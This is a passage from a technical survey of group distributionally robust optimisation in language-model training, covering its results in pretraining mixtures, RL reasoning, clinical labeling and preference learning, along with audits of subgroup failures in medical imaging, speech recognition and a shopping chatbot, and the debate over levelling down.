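| DoReMi, proportional | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| DoReMi, equal | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |
| OLMo | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

The proportional version did better than OLMo's mixture only on translation, where its lead shrank from 0.62 at the smallest budget to 0.01 at the largest. The equal version was far worse on everything. The reference weights, which the user has to choose, therefore mattered more than whether the mixture was set by DoReMi or by other means.

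Papers still often compare their methods with DoReMi, for example *GEM* (2026) and *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025). The comparison in *Nemotron-CLIMB* is somewhat uneven because its method tunes the mixture on validation data from three benchmarks, while DoReMi uses no benchmark data, although the tests also cover tasks outside those three benchmarks.

### Sorting problems by difficulty

Two methods in this field share the abbreviation GRPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training models to reason, and its "groups" are sets of answers to a single prompt. Group Robust Preference Optimization adapts group DRO to learning from people's preferences.

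In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checker marks them right or wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and one answer out of four is right, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the checker's marks on that prompt.

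Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added group DRO to this algorithm. They sort prompts into ten bins by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, and move prompts between bins as the model improves. Each bin has a score S, a moving average of its recent losses, and the method multiplies the advantages in that bin by

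$$\exp(0.65\, S),$$

up to a maximum of 15. Unlike in ordinary group DRO, the ratio between two weights does not keep growing while one group stays worse. A lasting difference of 1 between two scores gives a ratio of only about 1.9. The method also adjusts for the number of prompts in each bin, so that common bins do not dominate.

Panaganti and colleagues ran what they call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems. Success on the worst group was 33.9% with the standard algorithm, 37.7% with group DRO over fixed classes of problem, and 39.6% with the corrected update. The corrected update also spread the weights over about 24 groups instead of 12. Their main results are overall pass@8 scores on mathematics and science benchmarks, which do not measure success on the worst group.

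| Model | Standard algorithm | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These gains of 5 to 7 points are large, but each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which can overstate the performance of a method whose results fluctuate during training.

The last column is for a second method, which keeps the weights unchanged and varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12, with an average of four. In theory, the best number of answers is proportional to the square root of the variance of the training signal. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, they should get two and six answers per prompt, which makes the average noise 20% lower than giving each four.

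Late in training, the reweighting put most weight on bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, rather than on the problems that the model fails most often. This is probably because of how the loss is computed. The advantages for a prompt add up to zero, so at the start of each update the average loss in every bin is close to zero, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A bin of unsolved problems therefore need not have a high loss. This may help, since extra weight is wasted on a prompt where every answer is wrong, but it makes the method closer to a curriculum of learnable problems than to training on the worst group.

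### Categories of output and model size

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. The models mark passages and assign each passage one of nine codes, such as shared decision-making by the patient, and one of 38 sub-codes. The nine codes are the groups. The training set has only 448 messages.

STaR-DRO changes the weight update of group DRO in four ways:

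1. It uses a moving average of each group's loss, since a single batch may contain few examples of a group or none.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so that only relative difficulty counts.
3. It replaces the exponential update with one that can set a group's weight to exactly zero.
4. It turns the weights into multipliers between 1 and a cap U, and only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1.

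For G groups and a group with weight q above 1/G, the multiplier is

$$1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{Gq - 1}{G - 1}\right)^{0.75}.$$

Fodeh and colleagues present the fourth change as a way to avoid taking weight from easier groups, but those groups still lose influence because the loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers. Suppose there are nine equally common groups, one has q = 0.3, and U is 10. Its multiplier is 3.8, which gives it 32% of the total weight, against 30% in plain group DRO. The cap makes much difference only in more extreme cases. If one group had all the weight, plain group DRO would give the other eight no weight, while STaR-DRO would give them a combined 44%.

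The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of correct labels found, for the codes and sub-codes.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 79.2 / 67.8 | 80.0 / 68.7 | 81.5 / 69.3 |
| Llama 8B | 78.6 / 66.5 | 76.9 / 64.3 | 79.8 / 66.8 |
| Llama 3B | 78.9 / 64.9 | 76.7 / 63.6 | 80.0 / 66.0 |
| Llama 1B | 77.9 / 63.2 | 75.9 / 61.9 | 77.8 / 64.5 |

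Plain group DRO helped the largest model by less than a point and hurt the three smaller ones by 1.4 to 2.2 points. STaR-DRO did better than plain group DRO throughout. Fodeh and colleagues write that it improved both scores at all four sizes, but the 1B model's code score fell slightly, from 77.86 to 77.78.

There is little evidence that only a large model has enough capacity to do well on its worst group without doing worse on the rest. The comparison includes only one large model, and unlike the others, it used compressed 4-bit weights. On the 3B model, plain group DRO lowered the average validation loss on both rare and frequent codes, even though the F1 scores fell. A conflict between groups would have raised the loss on some of them. Instead, the model became better at predicting the tokens of the correct output but worse at choosing labels.

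With ordinary fine-tuning, the 3B model had a lower average loss on rare codes (0.31 for those with fewer than 50 annotations) than on more common ones (0.36 for those with at least 100). On the 70B model, STaR-DRO helped most with the second most common code in the data, halving its loss.

### Preferences that differ between populations

Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss on a pair is −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces the average of this loss with the average for the worst group:

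$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\left[-\log \sigma(z_\theta)\right]$$

The groups 𝒟_g can be populations of annotators, or tasks and topics within the data.

When populations disagree, this objective can keep the model from learning a preference. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the other 10% prefer B, and the prompt does not indicate who is asking. Minimising the average loss gives z = 2.2 in favour of A, with losses of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Minimising the worst loss gives z = 0, where both losses are 0.69 and the model favours neither answer more than the reference model did. This compromise may be reasonable if the disagreement is about tone, but not if the minority is mistaken about a fact.

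Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) independently tested Group Robust Preference Optimization in *FinRegQA-EU*, where they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 pairs of answers about European financial regulation. The method scored 2.06 out of 5 and DPO scored 2.09, with equally accurate citations. They did not report scores by group, so it is unclear whether the method helped the worst-performing group.

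### Choosing system prompts for the worst group

Group DRO can also guide the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, took medical questions from an existing benchmark and wrote their own financial questions. Both sets came in 24 styles that differed, for example, in language and how much the user seemed to know. A language model scored the answers on three measures of quality, giving 72 combinations of style and measure. The researchers looked for the prompts, out of 55, with the best score on the worst combination.

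Xu and colleagues allow a mixture of prompts instead of picking one. If one prompt has losses of 1 and 3 on two groups and another has 3 and 1, either prompt alone has a worst-group loss of 3, but choosing between them at random with equal probability gives each group an expected loss of 2. Each user still gets an answer from only one prompt. The expected losses are linear in the mixture's weights, so a computer can find the exact optimum. Xu and colleagues also require the mixture's average loss to stay within 0.5% of the lowest average loss of any single prompt.

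On new questions, across five models and two subjects, the worst score averaged 2.50 without a system prompt, 2.20 with the prompt that was best on average and 2.17 with the mixture, where lower is better. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from adding a good prompt, and the rest from attending to the worst group. Choosing the single prompt with the best worst-case score did not work reliably. Compared with the prompt that was best on average, it improved the worst score in three of the ten settings, worsened it in four and left it unchanged in three. The selection used only 20 questions per subject, so the worst of the 72 averages depended partly on chance.

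### Who ran the comparisons

Most of these results come from the people who developed the methods.

| Method | Baseline | Size of the baseline models | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Default mixture of the Pile | 8B | Its developers |
| Prompts sorted by difficulty | Group Relative Policy Optimization | 1.7B to 8B | Its developers |
| STaR-DRO | Ordinary fine-tuning, plain group DRO | 1B to 70B | Its developers |
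| Group Robust Preference Optimization | DPO | 3B | Rakhmasari and colleagues |
| Mixtures of system prompts | Best single prompt on average | Five existing models, no training | Its developers |

Outsiders also ran the test of DoReMi against OLMo's mixture, although they were proposing a rival method. Both outside tests were less favourable than the developers' own, but neither measured the loss on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues found that careful tuning of ordinary training removed most of group DRO's apparent advantage on images, which is a reason for caution about the remaining results.

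### Whether language models escape the perfect-fit problem

In theory, reweighting the training data loses its effect once a model fits all of it. Language models might avoid this, since pretraining often uses each text only once or a few times, and text is unpredictable enough to keep the loss above zero.

Pretraining fits this argument fairly well. Xie and colleagues trained their large model on at most 105 billion tokens, roughly half of the Pile if a token is about four bytes. The two DoReMi mixtures that were compared with OLMo's also gave very different models at the same compute, with losses of 1.47 and 2.42 on mathematics. But changing the mixture also changes which texts the model sees, whereas the theorems hold the data fixed and change only the weights. Raising the weight of a rare source also means that the model sees its texts repeatedly. DoReMi gave PhilPapers, a collection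 of philosophy papers, ten times its default share, so the model would have seen each paper about five times.

Later training repeats the data more. Panaganti and colleagues had 14,100 problems and used 256 at each step, so their runs of roughly 370 to 600 steps went through the data about 7 to 11 times. At the end, the 1.7B model was still far from a perfect fit, with about 45% of problems in the lowest bin. The 8B model had almost none there and most in the top two bins. Once a model answers a problem correctly every time, the advantages are zero and no weight can restore the training signal. This resembles the perfect-fit problem, even though the loss on the text never reaches zero.

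The most direct evidence is from Fodeh and colleagues, who trained for three passes and applied the robust weights only in the last two. With STaR-DRO on the 3B model, making the penalty on large model weights ten times stronger lowered the validation loss on all nine codes, so overfitting still mattered after very few passes. But they varied the penalty only for STaR-DRO, so the experiment does not show whether its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depends on regularisation, as group DRO's advantage did on images.

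## Audits and tests in medicine, speech and other uses

The benchmarks above include a group label for each example. Hospitals and companies often lack such labels and may not know which groups to check. Evidence from these settings comes mainly from audits, in which researchers test a finished system on different groups of cases and compare its error rates.

### Unmarked subtypes in medical images

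A medical label often covers several distinct conditions. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes tumours that look different on a scan. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call the presence of such unlabelled subtypes in the data hidden stratification. A model can score well overall and still perform poorly on one of these subtypes.

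Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80% of the images.

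The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The drain is a spurious feature, and the patients without one are those whose lives may still be in danger.

Two other datasets show that the size of a subtype is a poor guide to how well a model does on it. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were an eighth of all the fractures but more than half of those the model missed. On MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal images, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Joint disease is harder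 to see than metal, and the original labels counted only 60% of its cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the MURA gap clinically unimportant because joint disease is rarely urgent.

To isolate the causes, they trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, removing or mislabelling images of one subtype at a time. Either problem can cause failures on a subtype with little effect on the overall score. Removing 75% of the dolphin images lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Mislabelling a quarter of the dolphin images lowered accuracy on dolphins to 73%. For mountains, accuracy fell from 90% to 71% with fewer images and to 73% with wrong labels.

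Finding such subtypes without a radiologist is difficult. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried clustering images by the network's features. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster, so a person looking at the clusters might well have spotted the problem. On MURA, the clusters hardly differed.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to make networks ignore irrelevant variation, such as how an image was taken. Their features may then not separate images by it. Comparing patients by age, sex or other recorded attributes also misses problems tied to this variation. Group DRO has the same limitation because medical data often lack the records needed to define the groups, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes.

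### A commercial model without the gap

A later study found no such failure in a commercial product. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, which looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, including drains. For ordinary pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 over all 2,557 test cases and 0.986 over those without a drain. The largest drop among the four subgroups tested was 0.013, for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup that the training labels did not cover.

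Seah and colleagues think that labelling drains as a separate finding stops the model from treating them as a sign of pneumothorax. If so, the extra tasks helped the hidden group. But they did not compare it with a model trained on the same images to detect pneumothorax alone, so better images or more careful labels could also explain the result. A collapsed lung is harder to see when the patient is lying down, which might account for the one small drop.

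The study also included only 65 ordinary pneumothorax cases without a drain, and its test images came from the same population as its training images. The vendor funded the work and employed most of the researchers, although Oakden-Rayner was also an author.

### Moving a fair model to another hospital

The benefit of training for known groups may not carry over to a new hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They used six methods, including ERM and group DRO, on four diagnostic tasks, and grouped patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

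With ERM, the gap between patients aged 80–100 and those aged 18–40 was 20 percentage points for enlarged hearts. Group DRO closed this gap with a similar overall AUC, as did DANN, which trains a network to remove information about the patient's group from its features.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but the fairness gap was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five cases and below 0.5 in another three. It ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, by age, to −0.50 for pneumothorax, by sex and race. In the negative cases, choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

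This is unsurprising for group DRO, because a new hospital changes the images within each group as well as the mixture of groups. For example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, when they chose the models whose features contained the least information about the patient's group than when they chose the models with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN had the best average of the six methods. The evidence for these rankings is weaker than it looks, because the paper's p-values seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate data. Some are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which is impossible from a rank test on 42 settings.

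They also trained models on 14 findings at once, with much the same results, so sharing a model across tasks did not make fairness carry over to new hospitals. Accuracy can also fall at a new hospital. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside sites. Yet according to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing of clinical AI models at outside sites.

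### Speech recognition across speakers

The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate across 16 speakers from Washington State, two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups. They all read from the same list of words, each placed in the sentence "write … today".

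| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Using the same words, region and recording conditions rules out several other explanations for the gaps. But with four speakers in each group, one unusual voice can shift a group's average considerably. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, although IBM's error rate was the same for African American and Caucasian American speakers. They ran the tests in 2022, and the companies continually update these products, so the figures may not apply to current versions.

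Studies of natural speech have found larger gaps. Scott and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for Caucasian American speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that one of Amazon's transcription services had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients in conversations between nurses and patients at home. *Beyond Time Saved* adds that all four systems in that study did significantly worse for Black patients.

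Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar, but their speakers all read the same sentence, so their experiment could not detect an effect of grammar. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested both pronunciation and grammar on conversational speech. Leaving out "is" or "are", as African American English allows, raised the error rate in all five systems. Dropping a consonant at the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test", added 0.6 to 3.2 points, and the effect was reliable in only three of the five. The best of these systems was a very small version of OpenAI's Whisper, with an error rate of 28.5%, so larger models might behave differently.

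Word error rate also counts every error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found that measures based on meaning revealed biases against atypical speakers that word error rate had hidden.

### A chatbot and six dialects of English

Leaving out "is" can also cause errors in systems that take text input. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) audited Rufus, a shopping assistant that Amazon opened to its US customers in 2024. They used a rule-based program to rewrite Amazon's published example questions from Standard American English into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, 120 per dialect, which they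 entered by hand in Amazon's app.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in Standard American English. When a question about a particular product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%). When the question left out "is", Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69%) by searching for other products instead of answering.

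Because the prompts were otherwise identical, this audit can show what triggers the failure, which most audits can't do. But the sample is less varied than the counts suggest. The 108 and 36 prompts total 144, the number that six questions would produce in six dialects and four styles. Harvey and colleagues also caution that program-generated text is evidence of how Rufus handles dialect grammar, not of how well it serves real speakers, who may write to a chatbot differently. Rufus was still in beta testing at the time, so a later version may have fixed the problem.

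An audit's averages can also hide differences between groups. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven language models on 15 scenarios in English and Mandarin. The average size of the bias was almost the same in the two languages, at 0.133 and 0.128. But some demographic categories had more bias in English and others had more in Mandarin, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the averages.

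### From a gap to its cause

An audit can show that one version of a system does worse on some group of cases, but it seldom shows why. Researchers often blame scarce data. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), for example, attributes the gaps in speech recognition primarily to training data dominated by Standard American English. This is plausible, but the same gaps could arise because training minimised the average loss, or because shared parameters came to suit the larger groups. Separating these causes would require retraining the system with one factor changed, which outside auditors usually can't do with a commercial product.

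The choice of group can mislead, because patients who differ in one respect usually differ in others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* adjusted for this in a study of breast X-rays. After adjustment for race, age and breast density, a model was more likely to miss an abnormality when the tissue structure was distorted. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

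Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites work by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. The large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89% on Patois, while a medium-sized version trained further on their recordings had an error rate of 30%. Model size therefore can't have been the main obstacle. Scarce data probably was, but the comparison does not rule out interference between languages, because a model trained further on Patois alone no longer has to perform well on other languages.

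Madden and colleagues' fitted formula for the error rate is

$$\text{WER} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269},$$

where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. *TRIDENT* takes this to mean that more data helps more than a larger model, but the difference is slight: doubling the data cuts the error rate by 17%, and doubling the model cuts it by 16%.

None of these audits documents a deployed system trained with group DRO or a similar method. They show that the problem group DRO is meant to solve occurs in deployed systems, but not whether group DRO solves it there.

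### Levelling down

The gap between groups can shrink because the better-off group does worse. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first figure to 70% would close the gap without helping anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They point out that the most accurate way to equalise such rates usually raises the rate for the worse-off group and lowers it for the better-off one.

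Some fairness measures can favour a model that does worse on every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) describes a measure that depends only on how the groups compare with each other. Under this measure, a model that scores 0.50 and 0.60 on two groups counts as fairer than one that scores higher on both but has a wider gap.

The hospital study found some evidence of such drawbacks. For some tasks, the models with smaller fairness gaps had worse average precision and F1 scores, and the accuracy of their risk estimates differed more between groups. Their similar AUC does not rule out levelling down, because adding a constant to every score in one group changes how many of its sick patients the model misses but leaves the AUC within that group unchanged. A gap of 20 points could therefore close because the model misses fewer sick patients in the worse-off group or more in the better-off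 one. Each group's error rate before and after is needed to tell which happened.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) defends methods that minimise the worst group's loss, such as group DRO, against the objection that they encourage levelling down. These methods are meant to reduce harm to the worst-off group and to increase harm to others only when necessary. In the screening example, levelling down leaves the worst group's miss rate at 30%, so it does not improve the objective.

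This answers the objection that a method can harm one group without helping another, but not the objection that the harm can be out of proportion to the benefit. If the objective is to minimise the highest miss rate, a model with rates of 29% and 29% scores better than one with rates of 10% and 30%. With 100 cancers in each group, the first model would miss 58 instead of 40, to find one more in the worse-off group. A limit on the average loss, like the one in the study of system prompts, can prevent such trade-offs.

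Another option is to require a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that such a rule still leaves open which measure the minimum should apply to. That could be the share of cancers found, for example, or the share of healthy people spared a false alarm.
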